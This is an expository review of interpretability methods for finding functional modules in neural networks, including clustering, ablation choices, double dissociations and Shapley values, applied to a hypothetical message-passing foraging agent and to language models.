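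It is not clear which property of the units matters for clustering. *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks* reports that activity patterns in sigmoid networks resembled those in ReLU networks and differed from those in tanh networks. Sigmoid units level off as tanh units do, but they never become negative. Rectified tanh units never become negative either, yet Yang and colleagues found few clusters with them. The two studies measured different things, so their results do not contradict each other. Still, finding no clusters in an agent with tanh units does not show that the agent has no division of labour.

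Clusters of activity, like clusters of weights, need to be compared with a chance baseline. Yang and colleagues multiplied the activity of all units by a random rotation, which preserves the joint activity of the network but mixes the individual units. The FTV scores of the rotated activity looked clearly different from those of the original activity. *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* similarly compares neurons' responses recorded in two animal brain areas with randomised responses from a single bell-shaped distribution. Both areas differed significantly from chance.

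### Contrasting trials with and without messages

An experimenter could apply the FTV to the foraging agent by using trials in which the partner's messages are informative as task A and trials in which they are random as task B. Units with scores near +1 would be candidates for interpreting messages, but many could score near +1 for other reasons.

A unit that tracks the agent's position could have a high FTV even if it carries no information about the message. The agent might cross the whole grid to reach food its partner has found when messages are informative, but circle near its starting point when they are not. The unit's variance could then be 0.9 in the first condition and 0.1 in the second, which gives an FTV of 0.8. Moving differently also changes what the agent sees, so units that respond to the view are affected in the same way. The forager's network also estimates future reward,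 and units involved in this estimate may vary more when messages help the agent find food. If random messages make the task harder, units that store where the agent has already searched may vary more in that condition and wrongly appear specialised for silence.

The experimenter can remove many of these differences by replaying a recorded sequence of views and positions and changing only the incoming message. Any unit whose activity still varies depends on the message. But it may be a movement unit that responds because the message prompts a move, so the experimenter also needs trials in which the view alone prompts the same move. If the unit responds in these trials too, it probably serves movement in general.

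Finding the units involved in speaking needs a different contrast, because the forager sends an integer at every step and is never silent. The experimenter could compare steps on which the agent had the same view and made the same move but sent different messages. *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation* (2016) describes agents that do come close to silence. They were simulated cars that sent each other vectors of numbers at a road junction, and many of the vectors were close to zero even when the sender's hidden state was not. Steps with near-zero vectors could serve as a baseline, but the researchers studied the messages by recording them whenever one of two cars braked. If cars signal mainly when they brake, comparing steps with large and near-zero vectors will also pick out units for braking.

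The FTV also misses one kind of unit that matters for communication. A unit that acts as a switch for speech would be fully on throughout every message trial and off in every other trial. It would have no variance in either condition, so its FTV would be 0/0 and the usual threshold would remove it. Comparing the unit's average activity in the two conditions would find it.

*Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* computes the variance of each unit's activity separately for each period of a task, such as seeing a stimulus, remembering it and responding. One cluster of units was active when the network responded immediately to a new stimulus, and another when it responded from memory. In an agent, the same approach could narrow the search by separating units that receive a message from units that store it until the agent acts.

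### Why selective units may not be needed

Even with perfectly matched trials, a unit's selective activity is evidence that it carries particular information, but not that the network needs it. The rest of the network may not use the unit's output, or another unit may carry the same information, as in the networks trained with dropout.

Units can also become selective by accident when actions and messages share a network. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019) reports that agents in a game with randomly drawn payoffs sent messages that were correlated with their own actions but had very little effect on any agent's behaviour. When the researchers retrained the agents with separate networks for actions and messages, the correlation disappeared. The foraging agent computes both outputs from one hidden state, so a unit whose activity predicts the agent's messages may serve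 only to choose its moves.

### Activity-based modules in language models

Recent methods apply the same idea to transformers. In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) took three Qwen2.5 models and sorted their neurons, together with the texts they processed, into modules. The algorithm moves one neuron or text at a time to whichever module gives the best score. The score is high when neurons respond strongly to the texts in their own module and no module is very small. The algorithm scored higher than standard clustering methods, as expected, since those methods do not try to maximise this score.

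The method places every neuron in exactly one module, so finding separate modules does not show that the model's functions are separate. Yu and colleagues present this rule as a simplification that captures each neuron's main function. The method also favors modules of similar size, which is a problem for finding communication units because there may be only a few of them.

For each of many tasks in six models, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) selects the neurons with the highest attribution scores, which estimate how much each neuron contributes to the output. It then measures how much the sets for different tasks overlap and tests whether tasks from the same cognitive domain share more neurons than tasks from different domains. This is closer to a downstream measure, and it allows a neuron to serve several tasks instead of forcing it into one group.

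In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) tested whether language models depend on the groups that clustering finds. For each of 2,000 inputs, Xu recorded how strongly each attention head focused on a single position in the text, and counted the head as active if this exceeded the head's median. Xu then estimated how closely each pair of heads was linked, given the activity of all the others, and clustered the heads by these links. Xu also used existing labels for the heads to set the number of clusters and help choose which one to test, so the search did not rely on activity alone.

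In OLMo 1B, removing a cluster of ten attention heads cut the share of correct next-word predictions on ordinary text from 27.8 to 10.4 percent. In Pythia 1B, removing nine heads cut it from 27.9 to 21.1 percent. Both clusters did much more damage than random sets of the same size. Clusters found on an artificial copying task also did more damage than random sets, but OLMo got only 1 percent of those predictions right before any heads were removed, so its accuracy could not fall much.

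The method failed on OLMoE, a model that sends each word through a few of its many subnetworks. Xu found no meaningful clusters on ordinary text. After Xu sorted the inputs by the route they took through the model, one set of 637 inputs gave clusters that matched the labels better than those from any of ten random sortings. But removing the chosen cluster of 22 heads *lowered* the model's loss, by 0.65 on those inputs and by 1.25 on the rest. Removing random sets of heads lowered it by only 0.08 and 0.20. The result is slightly mixed, since the model's raw score for the correct word also fell on the 637 inputs, which counts as damage by Xu's criteria.

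Xu gives three reasons why heads might be active together. They may carry out a function jointly, they may share an input while contributing little, or they may all add a similar bias that the rest of the network cancels. Clustering gives the same result in each case. A search for selective heads can also miss necessary ones. In two models, heads that came to focus on the first word of a text were already necessary about two billion words of training before they developed that focus.

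## Whether clusters have functions of their own

Xu chose one cluster at a time and compared it with random sets of heads. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) compared nearly every cluster in a range of image classifiers with random groups, which shows how often clustering finds groups that matter. Béna and Goodman instead fixed the modules of a small recurrent network before training and then checked whether each took on its own function.

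### Importance and coherence

Hod and colleagues begin with an idealised modular network. Each group of neurons carries out one subtask, no two groups share a subtask, and the overall task requires every subtask. Removing a group should therefore lower the network's accuracy, since no other group can do the same work. Hod and colleagues call such a group *important*. The neurons in a group should also respond to related features of the input, because they serve the same subtask. A group whose neurons do this is called *coherent*.

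The researchers measured a group's importance as the accuracy lost when they set all weights into and out of it to zero. They measured coherence in three ways. The *class range* is the largest loss of accuracy on any class minus the smallest, so a group that only helped to recognise cats would have a wide range. For the *visualisation score*, they adjusted an artificial image until it excited the whole group as strongly as possible. A high score means that one image can excite all the neurons together. For the third measure, they showed the network this image and measured how widely its answer was spread over the classes.

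The clusters came from spectral clustering of either the graph of weights or a graph of activity. In the activity graph, the edge between two neurons is the square of their Spearman correlation, which compares the rank order of their activations across inputs. The edge is 1 if the two neurons always rise together or always move in opposite directions, even if the relationship is curved.

A cluster can span several layers, and neurons at different depths tend to represent different things. Hod and colleagues therefore split each cluster by layer and compared each piece with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. Without this matching, a cluster could seem important only because it was large or in a sensitive layer.

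### Why two summaries of the same data can disagree

The 19 random groups and the real cluster together fill 20 places, from most to least important. If a cluster is in place $r$, its percentile is $p=(r-\tfrac12)/20$, which runs from 0.025 to 0.975. The *Fisher statistic* combines the percentiles of all $n$ clusters:

$$F=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i$$

A cluster in first place contributes 3.69 to the average, and one in last place contributes 0.03. If clusters were no different from random groups, all 20 places would be equally likely and the expected average would be 0.98. A higher average means unusually many clusters are near the top.

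The *effect measure* describes the typical cluster instead. It is the average over clusters of $2x/(x+\mu)$, where $x$ is a cluster's score and $\mu$ is the mean score of its random groups. It ranges from 0 to 2, and 1 means no difference between the clusters and their random groups.

Suppose half of a network's clusters rank first and do 20 percent more damage than the average random group, while the other half rank last and do no damage. The Fisher statistic is 1.86, well above chance, but the effect measure is about 0.55, which suggests that the clusters are less important than random groups. Hod and colleagues count this pattern as a positive result because the clustering has found some groups that matter. Someone looking for a single message module would be right to do the same, since the search doesn't depend on whether most other clusters are important.

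### Important, but rarely tied to a class

The table gives the Fisher statistic for clusters found across whole networks, with the effect measure in brackets. The networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 have five training runs each.

| Network | Clusters from | Accuracy drop | Class range | Visualisation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | weights | 2.13 (1.123) | 0.91 (0.701) | 1.32 (1.003) |
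| | activity | 1.46 (0.883) | 1.00 (0.646) | 1.34 (1.020) |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | weights | 1.29 (0.837) | 0.84 (0.527) | 1.10 (0.998) |
| | activity | 1.73 (1.078) | 0.70 (0.543) | 1.09 (0.933) |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | weights | 1.50 (0.682) | 2.12 (0.407) | 1.46 (0.871) |
| | activity | 1.40 (0.926) | 0.97 (0.679) | 2.34 (1.327) |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | weights | 2.54 (1.205) | 0.49 (0.790) | 1.72 (1.043) |
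| | activity | 1.89 (1.129) | 0.63 (0.859) | 1.82 (1.066) |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | weights | 1.42 (0.926) | 1.13 (0.957) | – |
| | activity | 1.30 (0.979) | 0.92 (0.977) | – |

Every network had more highly important clusters than chance would produce, but the typical cluster was often no more important than a random group of neurons. The effect measure was 1.205 in VGG-16, which corresponds to about 50 percent more lost accuracy than for a random group. In the VGG network trained on CIFAR-10, it was 0.682, which corresponds to about half the loss for a random group.

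The clusters were almost never specific to a class. VGG-16's weight clusters have a Fisher statistic of 2.54 for accuracy drop but only 0.49 for class range, so removing a cluster tended to reduce accuracy more than removing a random group did, and the loss tended to be spread more evenly over the classes. The main exception is CIFAR-10, with a class-range statistic of 2.12, but even there the typical cluster was much less class-specific than a random group. The visualisation scores were more often above chance, which suggests that the neurons in a cluster process related features that several classes share.

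Weight clusters did about as well as activity clusters overall. Hod and colleagues found this somewhat unexpected, because the weight graph contains no information about how the network responds to inputs. Activity clusters had a clear advantage only in the visualisation scores on CIFAR-10.

The clusters might also be groups of near-identical neurons, like those that Lange and colleagues found after dropout. Hod and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that this is the whole explanation. First, clustering by activity should detect duplicates more easily than clustering by weights, yet it did not give reliably better results. Second, they trained VGG networks without dropout or a weight penalty, which should contain fewer duplicates, and report that importance and coherence often increased. This second argument is hard to assess because the study lists the same figures for these networks under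 both the removal tests and the visualisation tests, so at least one set must be a mistake.

In Filan and colleagues' work on two-digit sums, the n-cuts could not show whether any cluster handled the left or the right digit. Hod and colleagues trained fully connected networks on the same kind of sum and found that almost all the clusters in the first layer responded mainly to one side of the image, more clearly than random groups did. For the weight clusters, this is partly built in, because the graph includes the pixels and neurons with strong connections to the same pixels tend to end up in the same group. A forager's units with strong connections to the message input could form a cluster for the same reason, whatever the agent did with the message afterwards.

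Hod and colleagues present their method as a way to screen for clusters worth studying. It does not identify what a cluster does or how it works with other clusters. For a communicating agent, a cluster's importance corresponds to its necessity. The class range does not test whether a cluster serves one task but not another, because a class is only one possible answer within a single task.

### Modules fixed before training

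The clusters in an ordinary classifier might lack distinct functions just because their wiring is only partly separate. Béna and Goodman could rule out this explanation by controlling the number of connections between two modules. Each module receives one handwritten digit. The network should output one of the digits if both are odd or both are even, and the other digit otherwise. A module can recognise its own digit without help, and it needs only one bit from the other module, indicating whether the other digit is odd or even.

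The modularity of this network follows directly from its wiring. Each module has $n$ neurons and all $n^2$ possible connections inside it, and a fraction $p$ of the $n^2$ possible connections run in each direction between the modules. There are then $2n^2$ connections within modules and $2pn^2$ between them, so the share within modules is $1/(1+p)$. Since the modules are the same size, random wiring would put half of all connections within them. Subtracting this half gives

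$$Q=\frac{1}{1+p}-\frac12=\frac12\cdot\frac{1-p}{1+p}$$

Solving for $p$ gives $p=(1-2Q)/(1+2Q)$. Even at a Q of 0.35, where the maximum is 0.5, about 18 percent of the possible cross-connections remain. With 25 neurons in each module, that is about 110 connections in each direction, though the task requires only one bit.

The study uses three measures of how closely a module is tied to a digit:

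- *Probing*: after training, a new network learns to recognise the digit from that module's output alone. A high accuracy means that the module carries information about the digit.
- *Ablation*: a new readout learns to recognise the digits from both modules together, and the researchers then mask one module and see how much worse the readout does on each digit.
- *Correlation*: the researchers hold one digit fixed, vary the other, and measure how similar the module's hidden states remain.

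Béna and Goodman turn each measure into a score from 0 to 1. They first rescale it so that the chance level $b$ becomes 0, and then take the difference between the two digits for each module $m$:

$$\bar M(m,k)=\frac{M(m,k)-b}{1-b},\qquad F_m=\bar M(m,0)-\bar M(m,1),\qquad F=\frac{|F_0-F_1|}{2}$$

Here $k$ is the digit, numbered 0 or 1 by its position, and this $F$ is unrelated to the Fisher statistic. Suppose a probe on module 0 recognises its own digit 91 percent of the time and the other digit 19 percent of the time. Chance is 10 percent, so the rescaled values are 0.9 and 0.1, and $F_0$ is 0.8. If module 1 shows the reverse pattern, $F_1$ is −0.8 and the network scores 0.8.

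All three measures of specialisation stayed low until Q was close to its maximum. They draw on different evidence, so the low values are unlikely to be due to one poor measure.

The score can miss differences between modules that matter for communication. If module 0 recognises both digits perfectly and module 1 recognises neither, both differences are zero and so is the score. In networks where each module had its own output and the network used the more confident one, Béna and Goodman found that one module often produced all the network's answers while the other supplied it with context. They concede that this is arguably a form of specialisation. The score could likewise miss the division of work in an agent where one group of units prepares information for another.

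### Conditions that favour specialisation

Modules specialised more when the network had few resources. Béna and Goodman varied the number of neurons in each module and the number of connections between modules, and specialisation appeared as either number approached its minimum. When each module saw only its own digit, the number of connections between modules mattered most, because information about the other digit could arrive only through them. When both modules saw both digits, module size mattered most, and the modules began to specialise once a single module was too small to recognise both digits.

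The foraging agent is more like the second case, because its view and its partner's message both feed the same hidden state. If the result carried over, an agent with a hidden state much larger than its tasks require would be unlikely to develop separate units for messages. But Béna and Goodman trained their networks on labelled examples, and the result might not hold for an agent that learns from reward.

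Specialisation also required separable inputs. It declined when the researchers made the two digits equal more often, because one digit then gave a good deal of information about the other. It was stronger when the two modules received letters drawn from separate sets. Messages from a partner that mostly repeat what the forager can already see would resemble the pairs of equal digits.

Modules also specialised more when they shared one readout, and even more when a layer of five neurons stood between them and the output. Béna and Goodman suggest that such a narrow layer forces the modules to do most of the computation themselves.

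A module's specialisation also changed over time. When many connections joined the modules, their specialisation dropped as soon as they began to communicate. With noisy images it kept falling at later time steps, because each step brought new information worth exchanging. In another experiment the two digits appeared at random times. While only one was visible, both modules began to specialise in it, and the second module switched to its own digit when that appeared. Averaging a unit's activity over a whole episode could therefore hide a brief period in which it handles messages. It would be safer to measure each cluster separately at the step when a message arrives and at the steps after it.

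### Modules that arise from wiring costs

In his 2026 thesis, Béna let modules form during training instead of fixing them in advance. He placed the neurons of sparse recurrent networks in space and penalised long connections, as Liu and colleagues had done. The networks had to follow a path through a grid and apply the function found at each step. Béna compared them with otherwise matched networks that had a uniform connection penalty.

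The spatial penalty made the networks more modular. Across five spatial layouts, the average gain in Q ranged from 0.03 to 0.13. In one example with equal numbers of connections, Q was 0.16 without a layout and between 0.42 and 0.61 with one. The spatial networks also did better on sequences twice as long as those in training, by an average of 0.6 to 5.6 percentage points depending on the layout.

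To find out whether the modules had separate functions, Béna grouped the neurons once by their connections and once by which functions they responded to. He then replaced each cluster's activity with its average for a single time step and recorded how much this damaged each function. A cluster's *module specialisation score* is

$$S=1-\frac{H(q)}{\ln N}$$

where $q$ is the distribution of the damage over the $N$ functions and $H$ is its entropy, a measure of how evenly it is spread. The score is 1 if the damage falls on one function and 0 if it falls equally on all of them. With four functions, damage split equally between two of them gives 0.5.

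The spatial penalty improved the networks' modularity and performance, but their clusters were hardly more specialised than those in the matched networks. For the clusters based on connections, the average change in the specialisation score was about 0.001 or less for every layout, and the only two statistically significant changes were decreases. A second score, which measured how far each function depended on a single cluster, changed by less than 0.02. Clusters based on what neurons responded to gave similarly small differences.

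The evidence is divided. Béna notes that Zhang and colleagues reported in 2025 that structure and function did align in spatially constrained networks, using measures similar to his. He suspects that the task explains the difference, because in his task a network must keep track of its position to apply the right function, which makes the two computations hard to separate. Foraging with messages may have the same difficulty, since an agent that receives a message about where food is has to combine it with its own position before it can move.

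### Candidates for a message module

The results of Hod and colleagues suggest that weight clusters are better candidates for a message module than random groups, at least in image classifiers. But a cluster may still not be a message module, because both experiments on recurrent networks show that the wiring can be clearly divided while functions remain mixed. A high Q in the forager's hidden state would therefore be very weak evidence that any part of it was dedicated to messages.

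The next step could use random groups as a control, as Hod and colleagues did. The experimenter could remove each cluster, measure the loss on a task that requires messages and on one that doesn't, and compare the difference between the two losses with the same difference for random groups of equal size. Exclusivity concerns tasks, so this test uses the range over tasks instead of the range over classes.

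Nineteen random groups would be too few for finding a message module. Hod and colleagues pooled the results of many clusters, but this search may depend on just one. Even if that cluster has a more extreme result than all 19 random groups, its p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. An experimenter who tests 12 clusters needs a threshold of about 0.004 to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5 percent. With 999 random groups, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, which is below that threshold.

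A negative result would also apply only to the clusters tested. Béna and Goodman acknowledge that they could have missed a specialised group with neurons in both of their built-in modules, because they measured only those two modules. The forager's message units might likewise be spread over several weight clusters, in which case removing any one cluster would not have a distinctive effect.

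## Removing components and measuring the damage

Hod and colleagues damaged their classifiers by setting a cluster's weights to zero. This is one form of *ablation*, or lesioning. More often, experimenters leave the weights unchanged and overwrite a component's activation while the network runs. They must choose which component to overwrite, what value to use, which tasks to score, and which other components to compare it with. A poor choice can make a component look more or less important than it is.

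### What to put in the component's place

Overwriting an activation removes the information the old value carried about the current input and inserts a new value that may carry false information. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls these effects *deletion* and *spoofing*, respectively, but only deletion reflects what the component contributed.

Suppose a group of units carries the partner's message, which names one of four equally likely directions. The intact agent gives the named direction a probability of 97 percent and each of the others 1 percent. Its loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct direction, is 0.03. If we replace the group's activity with its activity from another randomly chosen episode, the agent is usually confident in a wrong direction, and its average loss rises to 3.46. If we instead use a constant that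 makes the agent give every direction 25 percent, the loss rises only to 1.39. Neither replacement contains any information about the real message, so the extra loss of about 2.1 comes from spoofing. The difference would not show up in accuracy, because the agent is right a quarter of the time in both cases.

Li and Janson compared several replacements in the language model GPT-2 small. The task was to predict the recipient's name in sentences where two people go somewhere and one gives the other an object. For each attention head and feedforward block, they measured how far ablation moved the model's predictions from those of the intact model. The last column below compares the damage from the best constant with the damage from each replacement, for the median component.

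| Ablation | Replacement value | Damage from best constant, as a share of this method's damage |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 11.1% |
| Resample | The component's value on another random input | 17.7% |
| Mean | Its average over the task's inputs | 33.0% |
| Counterfactual | Its value on a similar input without the relevant information | 88.9% |
| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage | 100% |

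For the median component, then, about eight-ninths of the damage from zero ablation was spoofing.

Zero ablation can give misleading results because zero is often an abnormal activation. A unit whose activation stays near 5 on every input carries no information, but later units have adapted to receiving 5, so setting it to 0 disrupts them. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, point out that a drop in performance after zero ablation could therefore come from the component's importance or from the abnormal activations. In a transformer, the disruption spreads easily because all components read from the same residual stream. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that a reduced model needed to keep more components to perform well when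 the rest were set to zero than when they were set to their mean activations.

Mean ablation keeps the unit that stays near 5 at its usual value, but the mean can be abnormal too. If a unit is −1 when the message is "north" and +1 when it is "south", its mean of 0 never occurs in the intact agent. Resampling always supplies a value that the component does take, but this value may be inconsistent with the rest of the network. Counterfactual ablation reduces the inconsistency by taking the value from a run whose input differs as little as possible, such as one where the forager has the same view and position but receives a different message. Li and Janson object that someone has to design the alternative inputs by hand for each task, and that a value that depends on the original input may still carry information about it.

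*Optimal ablation* replaces the component with the constant $a^*$ that does the least damage:

$$a^*=\arg\min_a\;\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathcal{L}\big(M_a(x),\,M(x)\big)$$

Here $M(x)$ is the intact model's output, $M_a(x)$ is its output with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between them. No replacement that ignores the input does less damage on average than the best constant. A random replacement's expected damage is an average over the constants it might pick, and the best constant does no more damage than that average. Researchers usually find the best constant by starting from the mean and improving it by gradient descent. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses up to 1,000 steps per component and stops early if the loss on separate data no longer improves.

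Mean ablation and optimal ablation can both miss a unit that switches a communicating agent's speech on. Suppose the unit has the value 1 whenever the agent speaks. If the experimenter computes the mean over only the steps on which the agent speaks, mean ablation sets the unit to 1 and leaves the switch on. Optimal ablation would also set it to 1, while zero ablation would silence the agent. To find switches as well as units that carry content, experimenters could compute the mean over silent and speaking steps together, or run zero ablation alongside the other methods and inspect any component for which the results differ.

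### Single and double dissociations

The table below gives invented accuracies for an agent on a task that requires messages and on a control task that doesn't.

| Condition | Message task | Control task |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 96% | 96% |
| Group A removed | 58% | 91% |
| Group B removed | 92% | 61% |
| Random groups of the same size removed, average | 88% | 92% |

Removing group A gives a single dissociation: the message task score falls by 38 points and the control task score by 5. Removing random groups lowers the scores by 8 and 4 points respectively, which suggests that the message task is more fragile. The ratio between the two losses may also change as the damage grows. If performance on the message task collapses once damage passes some threshold, a larger random lesion that lowers the control score by 5 points might also lower the message score by 38. The experimenter can check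 this by removing random groups of increasing size until the control score has fallen by 5 points.

Removing group B completes a double dissociation, which shows that the two tasks depend on at least two things that damage can affect separately. Suppose both tasks drew on one shared resource, and having less of it never improved either score. Removing A gives a lower message score than removing B, so it would have to leave less of the resource, but it also gives a higher control score, so it would have to leave more.

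Even if damage to two parts has opposite effects, one part need not be for messages and the other for everything else. David Plaut showed this in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995) with a network that he and Tim Shallice had built to model reading. One set of connections took the network from a word's spelling to a rough version of its meaning, and another set, the clean-up connections, moved that rough version towards the exact meaning. Damage to the first set impaired abstract words more than concrete ones, and severe damage to the clean-up connections did the reverse, yet every word used both sets. Concrete words had more features of meaning, which supported one another during clean-up. The network could therefore recover their meanings more easily from a poor rough version, but those words also depended more on clean-up.

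Plaut also compared individual lesions of the same size in the same place. Each removed a different random selection of connections, so their effects varied, and two lesions from the extremes could look like a double dissociation. This is a serious problem for neurologists, who often have only one patient with each pattern of damage. It is easier to avoid in an artificial agent, where the experimenter can repeat each lesion and retrain the network from new random weights.

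John Bullinaria and Nick Chater concluded in *Connectionist Modelling: Implications for Cognitive Neuropsychology* (1995) that the double dissociations in their networks without modules were artefacts of small size. In a small network, a few units can be unusually important for one task, but in a large network without modules, the effects of damage average out and only single dissociations remain. This only partly answers Plaut, whose result also held for average damage at two different sites.

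Plaut's network had two parts with different functions, and the double dissociation detected them correctly. But it would be a mistake to name each part after the words most affected by damage to it. An experimenter could make the same mistake with a communicating agent. For example, the forager may need to remember a message while walking. If the control task involves only food in plain view, a part that serves memory will look like a part for messages.

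### Lesions for a communicating agent

The control task should therefore require the same information and the same memory as the message task, and differ only in how the information enters or leaves the agent. For the forager, this suggests four tests:

- *Receiving*: an intact partner sends a message that indicates which of four directions leads to food, and the damaged agent has to go there.
- *Seeing a cue*: the same information appears in the damaged agent's view for one step and then vanishes.
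- *Sending*: the damaged agent sees where the food is, and an intact partner has to find it from the agent's message.
- *Acting*: the damaged agent sees the same thing and goes to the food itself.

Different parts of the agent would give different patterns:

| Part removed | Receiving | Seeing a cue | Sending | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads incoming messages | falls | spared | spared | spared |
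| Chooses outgoing messages | spared | spared | falls | spared |
| Code shared by sending and receiving | falls | spared | falls | spared |
| Memory for a direction | falls | falls | spared | spared |
| General code for directions | falls | falls | falls | falls |

A single score for communication would not distinguish the first three rows. If agents resemble human brains in this respect, the shared code is a realistic possibility. Zada, Nastase and Speer (2026), in *Linguistic coupling between neural systems for speech production and comprehension*, scanned pairs of people during free conversation and found that speaking and understanding rely on highly overlapping activity across the brain's language areas. However, this overlap does not show that damage would impair both abilities, and Broca's and Wernicke's patients lost one without the other.

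The tasks also need to be equally difficult. Each test here has four possible answers, so chance is 25 percent. If the control task had only two, a fall from 96 to 61 percent would remove about three-quarters of the agent's performance above chance, compared with about half on a four-answer task. Even if the intact agent is equally accurate on both tasks, damage may affect one more than the other. The experimenter could make the visual cue fainter or briefer until random lesions of several sizes impair receiving a message and seeing a cue about equally.

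Lesions that last a whole episode are also hard to interpret, because an agent that takes one wrong turn sees a different part of the grid from then on, and its later errors may have nothing to do with messages. A brief lesion avoids much of this problem. Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, used light to silence part of the frontal cortex in mice that had to poke their noses into ports at nearly the same time as a partner. One second of silencing before a poke made success much less likely, but the same silencing after a poke did not affect the following trials. In the forager, the experimenter could ablate a group only on the step when a message arrives in some runs, and only on a later step in others.

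### Compensation by other parts

Removing a component that carries messages may do no damage because other components make up for it. Some of these may be copies of it, as in the networks that Lange and colleagues trained with dropout. But language models can compensate even without dropout. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues removed one attention layer at a time from a language model and found that another layer then changed its output, partly restoring the prediction.

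This *self-repair* can occur without a dedicated backup. Rushing and Nanda, in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), traced part of it to the final normalisation step, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size. If removing a head makes the stream smaller, the rescaling enlarges everything that remains. In their experiments, this could restore up to about 30 percent of a head's lost direct effect. The repair was incomplete and varied between inputs. A small recurrent agent without a normalisation step can't compensate in this way, though it may still have backup components.

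Ablating components in combination can reveal what single lesions miss. The *Shapley value*, which comes from game theory, averages a component's contribution over all combinations of the others. If $N$ is the set of all $n$ components, and $v(S)$ is the agent's accuracy when only the components in $S$ are intact, the value of component $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

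This is the average gain in accuracy from restoring component $i$ when the experimenter starts with every component ablated and restores them one by one in random order. The values add up to the intact agent's accuracy minus its accuracy with every component ablated.

Suppose units A and B both help read messages. They may hold identical copies, either of which is enough, or they may form a chain that needs both.

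| Intact units | Accuracy with copies | Accuracy with a chain |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 25% | 25% |
| Only A | 95% | 25% |
| Only B | 95% | 25% |
| Both | 95% | 95% |

If the units are copies, removing A alone does not lower performance, so a single lesion does not reveal its role. A's Shapley value is 35 points, the average of the 70 points gained when A is restored first and the 0 gained when it is restored second. In the chain, removing A alone lowers performance by 70 points, but its Shapley value is again 35, because restoring A helps only when it comes second. The Shapley value identifies both units but does not show whether they back each other up or depend on each other. The interaction between them, $v(AB)-v(A)-v(B)+v(\varnothing)$, distinguishes the two cases because it is −70 for the copies and +70 for the chain.

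The exact calculation is impossible for most networks. An agent with 256 units has about $10^{77}$ combinations, so researchers sample random orders instead. In *Neuron Shapley* (2020), Ghorbani and Zou estimated the values of filters in the image classifier Inception-v3, and removing the 30 filters with the highest values destroyed its accuracy on ImageNet. But many of the sampled combinations lack most of the network, so abnormal activations can distort the result even more than they distort single lesions.

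For the forager, each of the four tests would give its own set of Shapley values. A group with a high value for receiving and a value near zero for seeing a cue would be a good candidate, even if removing it alone did little harm. But this would only show that the group contributes. Hanna and colleagues caution that necessary units may not be sufficient for the task, and that the search may have missed other relevant units.

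### Lesions in evolved and interacting agents

Researchers developed some of these methods on agents much like the forager. In *Emergence of Memory-Driven Command Neurons in Evolved Artificial Agents* (2001), Aharonov-Barki, Beker and Ruppin evolved recurrent networks in simulation to control foraging agents. The networks evolved a "command neuron" that switched the agent between modes of behaviour. In *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis* (2003), Aharonov, Segev and colleagues assigned each neuron in such agents a contribution, chosen to predict performance after several neurons had been lesioned at once. These contributions predicted performance significantly better than single lesions did. Keinan, Ruppin and colleagues then based the contributions on Shapley values in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (2004). The foraging agents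 in this work had no partner to communicate with.

Jiang and colleagues lesioned agents that did have partners. They trained ten pairs of artificial agents on a task similar to one they had studied in mice. Each agent had its own recurrent network of 256 units and moved about its own side of a divided arena. The pair earned a reward if both agents reached their "nose poke" locations within two time steps of each other. When the researchers removed the partner's position from the agents' input, success fell substantially, but it did not fall in a version where each agent could earn its reward alone. A test of the forager needs this kind of contrast, although the researchers here removed part of the input and not a component inside the network.

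Jiang and colleagues then chose two groups of units by their activity. "Proceed" units were more active when both agents were approaching their poke locations, and "hold" units were more active when the agent was close and its partner was far away. Removing up to 20 units from either group sharply reduced the number of successful trials. Removing the same number of random units had little effect, as did removing enough random units to match the variance of the selected ones. Matching the variance is a useful control because removing units that hardly vary would do little damage wherever they were.

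Removing the proceed units made the agents poke 73 percent less often but did not increase the number of missed trials, in which only one of them poked in time. After the hold units were removed, the agents poked about as often as before but missed more trials. This resembles a double dissociation, but both measures come from the same cooperative task, and they are not independent, since an agent that rarely pokes has few chances to miss. The result shows that the two groups contribute differently to cooperation, but not that either group is used only for cooperation.

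*Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems* (Zhang, Phi and colleagues, 2025) removed a set of directions in the activity instead of a group of units. One agent, the explorer, earned reward for visiting new tiles on a 10-by-10 grid. The other, the chaser, earned reward for visiting new tiles and for colliding with the explorer. Each had a recurrent network of 256 units and saw the other only within a 7-by-7 field of view. The researchers looked for directions in which the two networks' activity varied together. Trained pairs had many more of these shared directions than agents that earned nothing for interacting, even when those agents could see each other.

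To test whether the chaser used this activity, Zhang and colleagues removed its ten strongest shared directions before the network chose an action:

$$h'=(I-PP^{\top})\,h$$

The columns of $P$ are the ten directions, so $h'$ is the hidden state without its activity along them. The damaged chasers collided with the explorer significantly less often, kept it in view less of the time and stayed further away from it. Removing 25 random directions as a control caused no significant decrease in social behaviour. These directions did not overlap with the shared ones and together accounted for about as much variance. Since the lesion affected only the choice of action, the shared activity could still influence the hidden state at later steps.

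All three scores measure how well the chaser follows the explorer. If the shared directions are used only for interaction, the chaser should also explore new tiles as well after their removal as it did before. Even then, the directions might serve to follow any moving object. A control task with a moving target that is not an agent could test this.

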